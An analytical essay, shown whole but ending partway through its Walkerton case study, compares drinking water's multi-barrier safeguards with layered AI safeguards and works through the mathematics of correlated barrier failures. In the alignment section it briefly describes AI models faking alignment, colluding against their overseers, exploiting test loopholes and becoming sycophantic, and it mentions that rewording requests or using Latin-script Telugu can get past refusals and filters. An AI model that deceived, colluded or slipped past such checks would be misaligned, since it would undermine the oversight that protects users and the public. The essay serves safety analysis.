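# Applying the Drinking Water Multi-Barrier Approach to Layered Safeguards for Deployed AI

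## The drinking water approach and its proposed counterpart in AI

The multi-barrier approach is the water industry's practice of protecting the public with a series of safeguards instead of one. A supplier protects the river or well it draws from, treats the water, keeps the pipes secure, monitors the supply and prepares for emergencies. Each of these is a barrier, meaning a physical process, rule or working practice that lowers the chance of a hazard reaching people. No barrier works perfectly, so suppliers count on some to stop hazards that others miss.

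Nuclear engineers and computer security specialists call the general idea defence in depth, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now use that phrase for their own safeguards. These companies select the data a model learns from, train it to refuse harmful requests, check its inputs and outputs, monitor how people use it and respond to incidents. These measures look much like a water supplier's. If the similarity goes deeper, AI developers could learn from the water industry's more than a century of experience with how barriers fail, including how they fail together. Otherwise, the comparison could do some harm by leading people to trust AI safeguards because of water treatment's record.

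### From source to tap

After contaminated water killed seven people in Walkerton, Ontario, in May 2000, the province set up a public inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor. In Part Two of the Walkerton Inquiry report (2002), which covers drinking water safety in general, O'Connor describes five types of barrier: source protection, treatment, a secure distribution system, monitoring, and response.

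Drinking water starts as rain, which can pick up manure, sewage and farm chemicals as it runs into rivers and lakes or soaks into groundwater. Source protection keeps this raw water as clean as possible. Its methods include planning land use across a whole river catchment, upgrading sewage works, controlling what large farms discharge, and choosing a better source. O'Connor starts with source protection partly because dirty water can overwhelm a treatment plant that would cope with cleaner water. The overview chapter of the Walkerton Inquiry report adds that standard treatment cannot effectively remove certain contaminants, and that keeping them out of the source sometimes costs less than removing them later.

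Treatment usually begins by removing particles. Clay, silt and microbes mostly carry a slight negative charge, so they repel one another and stay suspended. In coagulation, operators add a coagulant, often an aluminium or iron salt, to cancel the charge, then stir the water slowly so that the particles collide and stick together in clumps. The larger clumps settle out, and filtration through sand beds or membranes catches much of what is left.

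Operators judge this stage by turbidity, the cloudiness of the water. An instrument shines a light into the water and measures how much scatters, giving a reading within seconds, whereas a laboratory needs about a day to grow bacteria from a sample. A rise in turbidity after the filters means that particles are getting through, and perhaps pathogens (disease-causing organisms) with them. Clear water can still be unsafe, since viruses and dissolved chemicals hardly cloud it.

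Disinfection comes next. Chlorine and ozone kill microbes, and ultraviolet light inactivates them so that they cannot multiply and infect. The methods differ in which microbes they work against. According to Taumata Arowai's *Multi-barrier approach*, a public guide from New Zealand's water regulator, chlorine deals with bacteria and viruses but does not protect against protozoa, single-celled parasites such as cryptosporidium and giardia. Suppliers need filters or ultraviolet light for those. The order of the steps also matters, because particles shelter microbes and use up chlorine. O'Connor treats it as obvious that surface water should be filtered before it is disinfected.

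Engineers state how well a step works as a log reduction, where each "log" is a tenfold cut in the hazard:

log reduction = log₁₀ (amount before ÷ amount after)

A 2-log treatment step leaves one organism in a hundred, and a 3-log step leaves one in a thousand. These values measure only the proportional reduction. If the raw water holds a million organisms per litre, a 3-log step still leaves a thousand per litre, so even a plant with excellent treatment depends on the quality of its source.

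Treated water then has to stay clean through what may be hundreds of kilometres of pipe. To secure the distribution system, suppliers keep pipes and reservoirs in repair, work on them hygienically and maintain the pressure. A drop in pressure can suck dirty water into the network from a customer's hose or trough, which engineers call backflow. Suppliers also rely on a chlorine residual, which is the chlorine left after some has reacted with other substances. The residual keeps disinfecting the water along the pipe, and a fall in its level can reveal fresh contamination, which uses chlorine up.

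O'Connor illustrates the need for the alarm with a 1980 outbreak near Bramham, England, that affected up to 3,000 people. A blocked sewer had leaked through fractured limestone into one of four wells. Customers had complained about the taste of chlorine, so the operators kept the dose very low, under 0.01 milligrams per litre. When coliforms, bacteria that indicate sewage, turned up in the treated water, staff had no equipment for checking chlorine beyond the dosing pump. They later discovered that the pump was sending all of its chlorine to the drain. An engineering article that O'Connor quotes recommended automatically shutting down the well pumps whenever the chlorine residual falls below a minimum, even at sources with an excellent record.

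That recommendation already belongs to the fourth and fifth barriers. Monitoring covers automatic instruments, alarms, logbooks and trend analysis, and response covers emergency plans and advice to boil water. Neither cleans the water. They guard against lapses by the people who run the first three barriers, and O'Connor's table of hazards reflects this. It lists pathogens and chemicals as the hazards for source protection and treatment, and infiltration and pathogen regrowth for distribution. For monitoring, it lists undetected system failures, and for response, the failure to act promptly or to tell health authorities and the public.

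Not every source counts five barriers. O'Connor notes that the number depends on whether a source includes management and training. New Zealand passed its Water Services Act 2021 after an outbreak at Havelock North in 2016 made more than 8,000 people ill. The Act defines the approach by four functions: keep hazards out of the raw water, remove them, kill or inactivate pathogens, and maintain quality in the pipes. It splits treatment into two functions and leaves monitoring and response to other provisions.

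### The condition attached to the barriers

O'Connor observes that government reformers of his time tended to see overlap and duplication as waste. He defends some duplication in public health because single barriers are never entirely effective. But he adds the condition that the series should consist of processes with low failure rates, "each of whose modes of failure is independent of the others". Independence means that learning of one barrier's failure gives no information about whether another has failed. Adding up log reductions assumes this independence.

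A page later, O'Connor states a weaker version of the requirement, that suppliers should choose barriers so that the failure of one does not result in the failure of all. Suppose a storm muddies the river until the filters clog, and also cuts power to the chlorine pump. Both barriers fail on the same night, though neither failure caused the other. The storm is a common cause, meaning a single event or condition that weakens several barriers at once. A supplier can meet the weaker requirement and still be vulnerable to common causes. Taumata Arowai's guide notes that even the weaker requirement can go unmet, since one barrier's failure can cause others to fail.

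### How developers make and protect an AI model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI model into six stages. In the first, developers and data workers collect a very large number of examples from across the internet, then clean and sort them. In the second, pre-training, the model processes these examples for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training software adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, called "weights", until the model predicts the data well. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way.

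Post-training, the third stage, shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it good answers to imitate and use reinforcement learning to reward some outputs and penalise others. The fourth stage, system integration, joins the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and tools that let it act on a computer. In the report's example, the model GPT-5 becomes part of the system ChatGPT. In the fifth stage, deployment, developers either offer the system through an online service they control or publish the weights for anyone to download. In the sixth stage, they monitor the system's performance and update it.

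Nearly all of these stages have safeguards. In data curation, developers choose what a model will learn from and can remove material such as dangerous technical knowledge. Safety training, part of post-training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. One common method rewards answers that human raters prefer. Another, adversarial training, uses malicious users' tricks against the model and trains it to handle them.

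Developers place runtime filters around the finished model. These are rules or classifiers (programs that sort text or actions into categories, such as harmful and harmless) that check requests, outputs or actions while the model is in use. Deployment monitoring checks a model in use for misuse, faults or misbehaviour, sometimes after the event. Monitors can examine users' conversations, the model's internal computations or its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. Deployers who find a problem can block the content, flag the account or shut the system down.

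### Who recommends layers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends combining safeguards because each has known weaknesses. Its example is a system with a safety-trained model, input filters, output filters and content monitors. The report defines defence in depth as "layers of independent safeguards", where others can still prevent harm if one fails. It compares this to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk substantially though none is fully effective. The report adds that layers mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about diffuse effects on society such as lost jobs.

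For O'Connor, engineers must make their barriers independent by choosing them carefully. The AI report instead includes independence in the definition, which cannot show that the safeguards in any actual stack are independent.

AI developers have adopted the language of defense in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle" for a section that covers sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while its own staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Another section covers incident response and disclosure. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI had concluded from an incident in July that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon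 Safety & Security Report* (2026) arranges its mitigations in a similar order, from model training to safeguards at the time of use to monitoring and account enforcement after launch.

Opinion on the earliest barrier is less settled in AI than in drinking water, where source protection is uncontroversial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports emerging research in which work on pre-training data built strong safeguards into models. It proposes that developers share tools for removing material such as bioweapon protocols, which no developer benefits from keeping, but acknowledges that the experiments are expensive and error-prone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is more doubtful and questions whether developers of the most advanced models can control safety "at the source".

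All this establishes that layering is the accepted advice. It is not evidence that the layers work, or that they fail separately.

### The mapping, as a hypothesis

The table pairs each of O'Connor's barriers with an AI safeguard that does roughly the same job.

| Water barrier | What it does | Proposed AI counterpart | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source protection | Keeps contaminants out of the raw water | Data curation | Keeps harmful material out of the training data |
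| Treatment | Removes, kills or inactivates contaminants | Safety training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended |
| Secure distribution | Keeps treated water clean on its way to the tap | Runtime filters | Check requests, outputs and actions while the model is in use |
| Monitoring | Detects contamination and faults | Deployment monitoring | Detects misuse, faults and misbehaviour |
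| Response | Limits harm through shut-offs and boil-water advice | Incident response | Limits harm by suspending accounts, correcting or withdrawing a model, and disclosing what happened |

The hazards in drinking water are pathogens and chemicals. The hazards in AI are harmful output, misuse and misbehaviour. Harmful output is content that does damage even when nobody intends it, such as misleading medical advice or flawed code. Misuse occurs when someone deliberately seeks help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Misbehaviour is action by the model against its developers' or users' intentions, such as exploiting loopholes in the tests meant to assess it.

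The mapping is a hypothesis with two parts. The first is that the safeguards in each row serve comparable functions, so that each lowers the hazard even when another has failed. The second is that they fail in comparable ways, including together and from common causes. Evidence that runtime filters stop only what a safety-trained model already refuses would count against the first part. The second part would be wrong if AI safeguards were either more or less likely to fail together than water barriers are.

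Some of the parallels are closer than one might expect. Disinfection creates chemical by-products, which O'Connor lists among the hazards at the treatment stage. Safety training can also create hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a model trained too hard for human approval may become deceptive or sycophantic (pandering to the user). Backflow has a counterpart as well. A malicious request enters an AI system at the customer's end, through the same opening that delivers the product, and a runtime filter on requests works somewhat like the valve that stops dirty water from running back up a hose.

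Backflow also shows where the analogy between drinking water and AI is weaker. Backflow is an accidental result of pressure changes, while people who misuse AI systems act deliberately, notice what gets through and use it in their next attempt. An AI safeguard's failure rate therefore depends on who is attacking it and how hard they try. This is much less true of a sand filter, because pathogens don't deliberately adapt to get past it.

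Safety training is also an awkward match for treatment. Filtration removes particles from the water, but a model trained to refuse a question may still hold the answer, and users can sometimes get it by rewording the request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Sandboxing, which OpenAI lists among its main measures, has no row in the table. The closest match is secure distribution, but a water main is mostly there to protect the water from outside contaminants, while a sandbox confines the model.

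The mapping also assumes that the developer runs the service. A developer that publishes a model's weights is closest to a water supplier that sells its customers the well. Anyone can then run the model without the runtime filters and outside any monitored environment, and can remove much of its safety training. The developer cannot recall it. The only remaining barriers are data curation and whatever safety training survives.

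### Earlier comparisons

A handful of web and preprint searches in December 2026 found no published work that applies the drinking water approach to AI at length, though some may exist. The searches paired the multi-barrier approach, Walkerton and food-safety methods with AI safeguards and language models. Comparisons between AI and other industries are common.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from system safety, a field with decades of experience of accidents in automated systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) examines how governments regulate other complex technologies. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects, from many fields, strategies that need no probability estimates and applies them to systems built on large language models. These strategies include making a system stronger than strictly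 necessary, designing it to fail safely, and dividing it into compartments so that damage cannot spread. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) borrows the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, from other safety-critical industries. The company admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of AI capability brings unforeseen complexity.

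One of the two works closest to the water comparison is *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, in which Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, developers must show that their products meet the standard, and outside inspectors check at the start and again later. Behrens and Özcan found that AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves. The paper covers who sets and enforces the limits, but not how one safeguard's failure relates to another's.

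The other is Bert Hubert's *Cybersecurity Is Like Food Safety*, an essay about computer security in general. Hubert's model is HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), which took shape in the 1960s when NASA needed safe food for space missions. A kitchen or factory identifies the points where it can control a hazard and measures there continuously. For example, hot food must stay at 57°C or above, and staff must check it every four hours or label it with a time for throwing it away. Failing to measure breaks the rule even if the food stayed hot enough. Hubert complains that organizations buy equipment for computer security, whereas food safety demands constant practice. He mentions in passing that water treatment has since adopted HACCP's ideas.

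That borrowing matters here because it brings in operational monitoring, which checks whether a barrier is working rather than whether the final product is clean. At Bramham, the staff could test the final product and found coliforms in it, but they had no chlorine reading beyond the pump. The fourth row of the table blurs this difference. An AI developer that counts harmful conversations is testing the final product. Sending known test attacks through a runtime filter every day, to confirm that it is switched on and still catches them, would be closer to reading the chlorine level.

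## Theory: what several barriers achieve together, and when independence fails

The case for using several barriers rests on multiplication. Suppose a million pathogens enter a treatment plant and the first barrier misses 1% of them, so that 10,000 get through. If the second barrier also misses 1% of what reaches it, 100 remain. The joint miss rate, meaning the share that gets past both, is then 1% × 1% = 0.01%. For independent barriers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

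joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂

Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so these two independent 2-log barriers give 4-log protection.

This arithmetic makes mediocre barriers look excellent when there are many of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one AI safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they still fail 10% of the time, which is worse than the single technique. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) does a similar calculation for a chatbot, using invented numbers. The model refuses 60% of malicious requests, a runtime filter on requests catches 70% and another on outputs catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% of malicious requests get past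 all three.

The word "also" in the water example needs checking. The second barrier misses 1% of all pathogens, averaged over the year, but multiplying the miss rates assumes that it misses 1% of the pathogens that got past the first barrier.

A barrier's miss rate also depends on the hazard. The US National Research Council's *Issues in Potable Reuse* (1998), a study of turning treated wastewater into drinking water, notes that disinfectants do not reduce chemical risks and may add to them, while activated carbon removes many chemicals but few viruses. Similarly, in Darapaneni and colleagues' model, adding the filter on requests only lowers the miss rate from 80% to 76% for malicious instructions hidden in a document that the chatbot retrieves, because that filter does not check the document.

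### The exact formula for two barriers

Calculating the joint miss rate requires knowing how strongly the two barriers' misses are correlated. For each barrier, a hazard scores 1 if the barrier misses it and 0 if the barrier stops it. The average score is p₁ for the first barrier and p₂ for the second. The product of a hazard's two scores is 1 only if both barriers miss it, so the average product is the joint miss rate.

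Statisticians call the average of the products minus the product of the averages the covariance. It follows directly that:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give this equation for two computer programs that could fail on the same input. Covariances are hard to interpret, so it helps to rewrite the equation using the correlation, ρ, which is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Substituting this gives:

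joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate that multiplication predicts. In the second, the square root measures how much the two sets of scores vary, and ρ measures how closely they vary together. When ρ is zero, the second term vanishes and multiplication gives the correct rate. A positive ρ means more joint misses than multiplication predicts, and a negative ρ means fewer. If each barrier misses 1% of hazards and ρ is 1, both miss the same hazards, so adding the second barrier leaves the miss rate at 1%.

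The formula is exact and makes no assumption about why the barriers miss. When misses are rare, even a small correlation greatly increases the joint miss rate. For two barriers that each miss 1%, a correlation of only 0.01 roughly doubles the joint miss rate, from 0.01% to 0.02%. The effect grows as the barriers improve. With a correlation of 0.16, two barriers that each miss 0.1% have a joint miss rate about 160 times what it would be if they were independent.

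### Two barriers and a storm

Suppose that filtration and chlorination each miss 0.1% of pathogens on ordinary days, which make up 95% of the year. On the other 5%, storms muddy the river and disrupt the power supply, and each barrier misses 18.1%. Within each kind of day, the barriers fail independently. For simplicity, the same number of pathogens arrives every day.

| Kind of day | Share of days | Each barrier misses | Both miss |
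|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Storm | 5% | 18.1% | 3.28% |
| Whole year | 100% | 1% | 0.16% |

Each barrier's average miss rate is (0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 18.1%) = 1%, so multiplying the averages gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%, or 4-log protection. Multiplying the rates within each kind of day and then averaging gives the true joint miss rate, which is about 0.16%, or sixteen times higher. Nearly all of these joint misses happen during storms, and they reduce the actual protection to about 2.8-log.

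Solving the formula for the correlation gives about 0.16. Most people would call that weak, and an engineer who saw it in plant records might well ignore it.

Testing in good weather would be even more misleading, because each barrier would look like 3-log and the pair like 6-log, over a thousand times better than the pair's true performance. The example also understates the risk, because real storms tend to wash extra manure and sewage into rivers, so more pathogens would arrive on the days when the barriers are weak.

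Littlewood and colleagues prove the general point that two systems can fail independently under each set of conditions without failing independently overall. If the same conditions make both more likely to fail, one system's failure is evidence that those conditions hold, and so that the other is more likely to fail too.

### Four ways of failing together

Barriers can fail together because of a common cause, because one depends on another, because some hazards are hard for all of them to stop, or because people who rely on one barrier neglect another. Distinguishing these problems is useful because they need different remedies.

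The storm is a common cause. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures that share an external cause from cascading failures, in which one failure causes the next. Engineers can deal with a common cause by protecting the barriers against the event or by making sure it can't reach all of them. For example, a backup generator for the chlorine pump would keep a power cut from reaching every barrier.

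Dependence is more a matter of how the barriers are built. The National Research Council warns against counting sedimentation and filtration as independent when both need good coagulation beforehand, a weakness that contributed to the 1993 *Cryptosporidium* outbreak in Milwaukee. It gives a deep intake pipe and disinfection as an example of two barriers that are independent against microbes. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a similar weakness in an AI design with two models, where one reads untrusted documents but cannot act, and the other can act but receives only the first model's summaries. If an attack gets through the channel between them, the design is reduced to a single layer.

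Hard cases cause trouble even when the barriers share no equipment and nothing unusual has happened. The best theory of this comes from software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same safety-critical program, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee defined an input's difficulty, θ, as the probability that a program written at random for the task would fail on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

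joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So programs by teams that never spoke to each other should still be expected to fail together more often than multiplication predicts. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case of five inputs and four possible programs. A program fails 0.58% of the time on average, from which multiplication predicts 0.0034% for a pair. The true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. (The storm example has the same mathematics, with days in place of inputs.)

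In a 1986 experiment that supports this, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far too often for their failures to plausibly be independent.

Deliberately using different methods can reduce shared failures. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for another. The variance then becomes a covariance between the two sets of difficulties, which is smaller and can be negative. In theory, two programs could therefore fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this in a real application. Choosing barriers with different weaknesses is still sensible, and water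 suppliers do this when they add ultraviolet light to treat protozoa that survive chlorine.

For AI safeguards, Darapaneni and colleagues suggest two likely sources of shared hard cases. A model that judges another model's output may fail on the same input if both come from the same family. If a request filter can't parse Telugu written in Latin letters, the output filter probably can't either.

### When one barrier leads people to neglect another

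The last way barriers can fail together involves the people around them. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

The design researcher Don Norman summarises Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). One is again the common cause, since an added component often shares a weakness with existing ones. Another is shirking, where people check less carefully if they know others are checking too. The third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel safer. Norman's example is a machine with a second limit detector, whose operators become willing to run it past the first. On shirking, he cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently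 because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects the number of reviewers contributed, but a single crash can't show that.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model whose results depend heavily on its assumptions. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two give 84% protection, five give only 56%, and six give none. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead had each added guard reduce effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. If the reduction is only 5%, protection rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn noted that nobody had public data on how strong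 these effects are, and that larger teams have other advantages, such as never having to leave one person alone with a critical task.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation was built from those hypotheses, so it shows what would follow if they were true, but is weaker evidence that guards behave this way.

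Neglect changes p₁ and p₂ themselves. If an AI developer put less effort into safety training because it trusted its runtime filters, its first barrier would be worse than the one it originally measured. Multiplying the old miss rates would then give the wrong answer, even with a correlation of zero.

### What water engineers do instead of assuming independence

The National Research Council recommends testing a set of independent barriers by adding up their log reductions, subtracting the largest, and checking whether the remainder still meets the target. In its hypothetical example, a plant needs 9-log removal of one pathogen. Its treatment steps provide 16-log together and 11-log without the best step, so the plant passes. For another pathogen, the same plant needs 10-log but provides only 8-log even with every step working. A different design that includes membranes provides 17-log against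 that pathogen and 12-log without its best step, so it passes.

This test covers the loss of any one barrier for any reason, but not a storm that weakens two, because it still adds the remaining log reductions as if the barriers were independent.

Barriers also seldom fail completely. Most perform better on some days than on others, and the Council observes that using several reduces the chance of a very bad day even when the average risk is about the same. Engineers can account for this variation by replacing each fixed miss rate with a range of possible results, as an appendix to the National Research Council study describes. For each step, they estimate how likely each outgoing concentration is, given the concentration coming in. A computer then draws random values for the source water and every step, calculates the final concentration, and repeats this many times. If two steps tend to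 do badly together, the calculation has to include that correlation.

The data are hard to get. The Council's example uses a few virus measurements from lime treatment at Water Factory 21, a water reclamation plant in California. They covered only the 10th to 90th percentiles of performance, so anything more extreme had to come from extending a fitted curve. Data like these would leave out the worst 5% of days, which cause nearly all the joint misses in the storm example.

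Haas and Trussell (1998), in *Frameworks for assessing reliability of multiple, independent barriers in potable water reuse*, offered two ways to assess a series of barriers: a more formal version of the multi-barrier idea and a probabilistic analysis. The water industry had by then relied on multiple barriers for decades, but Haas and Trussell wrote that engineers needed much more information to use either method, including how processes fail and how often each reaches a given level of performance.

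### Which AI alignment techniques share failure modes

Dung and Mai ask a similar question about alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as intended. They couldn't measure correlations, so they looked for conditions under which several techniques would fail. They call these conditions failure modes and consider seven:

- **Cost:** safety costs so much money or performance that developers won't pay for it.
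- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is about as difficult as doing it.
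- **Bad generalisation:** the model behaves well in situations like those in training and dangerously elsewhere.

They then went through seven techniques and decided, by argument, which conditions would defeat each one.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Failure modes in Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the good ones | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
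| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another model rates the answers, following written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue, and a human judge picks the winner | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation; cost unclear |
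| Representation engineering | Developers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains them on the combined result | Cost, bad generalisation |

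The first three techniques are the easiest to add to existing training methods, but they share five failure modes, and Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone is very risky. They attribute much of the overlap to the fact that all three work on a model that has already acquired most of its abilities in pre-training, which is a common cause in the terms used above. Hard evaluation is closer to the problem of hard cases, because every technique that learns from ratings becomes unreliable if nobody can tell whether an answer is good.

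They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two share only one listed failure mode, bad generalisation. Whether they would work together in practice is unknown. They also recommend more research on Scientist AI and iterated amplification, perhaps with public money, since companies in a race may not accept the cost.

Much of this rests on judgement. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say that neither list is exhaustive. They based the entries on reasoning about each technique, with some support from published experiments, and a reasonable person could change several of them. Their discussion also doesn't always match their table. In the discussion, they describe capability jumps as a failure mode for Scientist AI, which the table marks as unclear. They also write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but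 the table lists neither as a failure mode for it. If the discussion is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two and looks much less attractive.

The table also doesn't give enough information to calculate a joint miss rate. Knowing that two techniques share a failure mode is like knowing that two water barriers both get worse in storms. It is a reason to expect their failures to be positively correlated, but it doesn't show how often storms come or how much worse the barriers get. The paper also covers only techniques that shape the model itself, leaving out deployment monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai expect to be useful additions because they work so differently.

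Foom, an online magazine, stated the findings more strongly than the paper does, writing that the methods companies use all tend to fail at once in certain foreseeable situations. One reader objected that correlations don't matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make normally unrelated failures coincide. The objection has some merit, because a miss rate is an average over some mix of cases, and an attacker changes the mix. For example, an attacker might combine a trick that gets past the runtime filter with another that gets past safety training, even if ordinary requests almost never get past both.

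But the objection goes too far, because an attacker has to search longer when fewer requests beat both barriers. An attacker who tries requests at random needs about 10,000 attempts on average to succeed at a joint miss rate of 0.01%, compared with about 600 at 0.16%. A clever attacker will need fewer in either case, and only testing with real attacks can show how many fewer.

### Why correlated barriers can still be worth having

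A correlated barrier can still reduce risk. As long as either barrier can stop a hazard, the joint miss rate can't be higher than the lower of the two individual rates, and it falls below the first barrier's rate whenever the second catches something the first missed. In the storm example, the second barrier stops 84% of what gets past the first. This is a reduction of about 0.8-log instead of the expected 2-log, but it still cuts the number of pathogens reaching people to about a sixth.

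Experiments with software give similar results. In one that Littlewood and colleagues describe, a backup program took over when the main program failed a check, which prevented about 70% of failures. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, even though the failures were clearly correlated. Some groups did worse than some individual programs, which can happen when two bad programs outvote a good one. A series of barriers avoids that problem because each can stop a hazard alone, but it also produces more false alarms. In Darapaneni and colleagues' model, the two runtime filters together block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

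A correlated barrier may still be a poor use of money. In the storm example, adding an independent barrier that misses 10% would lower the joint miss rate to 0.1%, compared with 0.16% from adding the correlated barrier that misses only 1%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often favour techniques that fail separately from the rest, even if they fail more often.

Finding out how much a second barrier adds requires testing the barriers together, which takes many tests if done directly. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 times requires about 46,000 tests without a failure. A check that needs fewer tests is to collect hazards that got past the first barrier and see how many also get past the second. In a hundred such cases from the storm example, about one would get past the second barrier if the barriers were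 independent, but the true number would be about sixteen. The sample must include storms, because a hundred cases collected only on ordinary days would probably include none that got past both barriers.

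## Two outbreaks examined barrier by barrier: Walkerton and Milwaukee

Investigators documented the outbreaks in Walkerton, Ontario, and Milwaukee, Wisconsin, in enough detail to trace the hazard through each barrier. Walkerton's small utility had broken the rules for decades, while Milwaukee's large one complied. Both outbreaks followed heavy rain. In each, several barriers failed within days of one another, and officials warned the public only after many people were ill.

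### Walkerton, May 2000

Walkerton had about 4,800 residents and three wells. A municipal utility ran the wells under its general manager, Stan Koebel, and his brother Frank, the foreman. In May 2000, the bacteria *E. coli* O157:H7 and *Campylobacter jejuni* got into the water. More than 2,300 people fell ill, 27 of them developed a dangerous kidney condition, and seven people died. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) reconstructed the events from nine months of hearings with 114 witnesses.

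Groundwater often needs less treatment than river water, because soil and rock filter it slowly and most bacteria die on the way down. Well 5 had little of this protection. Only 2.5 metres of soil covered the bedrock, and all the water came from heavily fractured limestone less than 8 metres below the surface. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Physical Causes of the Contamination* lists warnings dating back to the well's construction in 1978. In the first pumping test, faecal bacteria appeared within 24 hours. In 1980 the untreated water contained up to 230 faecal coliforms per 100 millilitres, far more than a secure well should. But the treated samples were all clean, and Ontario's environment ministry attached no conditions to the well's approval. The clean results showed that chlorine was working at the time, but they also made it easy to overlook that it was the only barrier left.

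Walkerton received 134 mm of rain between 8 and 12 May 2000, including 70 mm on the last day. Steve and Elizabeth Hrudey's account in the National Academies' *Lessons from Waterborne Disease Outbreaks* cites an estimate that the region gets that much rain over five days in May about once in 60 years. In late April a farmer had spread manure near Well 5, following accepted practice. The rain probably washed bacteria through a gap in the soil, such as a fence-post hole, and into the fractures that fed the well. All six *E. coli* O157:H7 samples from the farm's cattle had the same DNA pattern as 92% of the samples from patients.

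Chlorine should have killed these bacteria. How well it works depends on a simple subtraction:

chlorine residual = chlorine dose − chlorine demand

Chlorine demand is the amount of chlorine that reacts with microbes and other substances in the water. Ontario's guidelines called for a chlorine residual of at least 0.5 milligrams per litre after 15 minutes. Two engineers separately estimated that the utility's dose at Well 5 was about 0.4 milligrams per litre. The utility therefore couldn't have met the guideline even if the water had no chlorine demand. When the contaminated water arrived, it used up the chlorine, and live bacteria entered the pipes.

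This result shows that a barrier's log reduction can vary with conditions. Chlorine can kill well over 99% of these bacteria while the dose exceeds the demand, but it may kill very few once the demand exceeds the dose. A test on a dry day would have measured only the higher kill rate.

### The readings nobody took

The utility's staff were supposed to measure the chlorine residual every day, and a fall in it would have revealed the contamination. For more than 20 years they had skipped most of the measurements and written down invented figures, nearly always 0.5 or 0.75. The log for Well 5 shows 0.75 on all nine days the well ran in the first half of May. Nine identical readings were not believable, because the instrument could show differences of 0.01. The readings were also higher than the estimated chlorine dose, which is impossible for a residual. On 13 May, the day after the heaviest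 rain, Frank Koebel visited Well 5, took no chlorine reading and entered 0.75.

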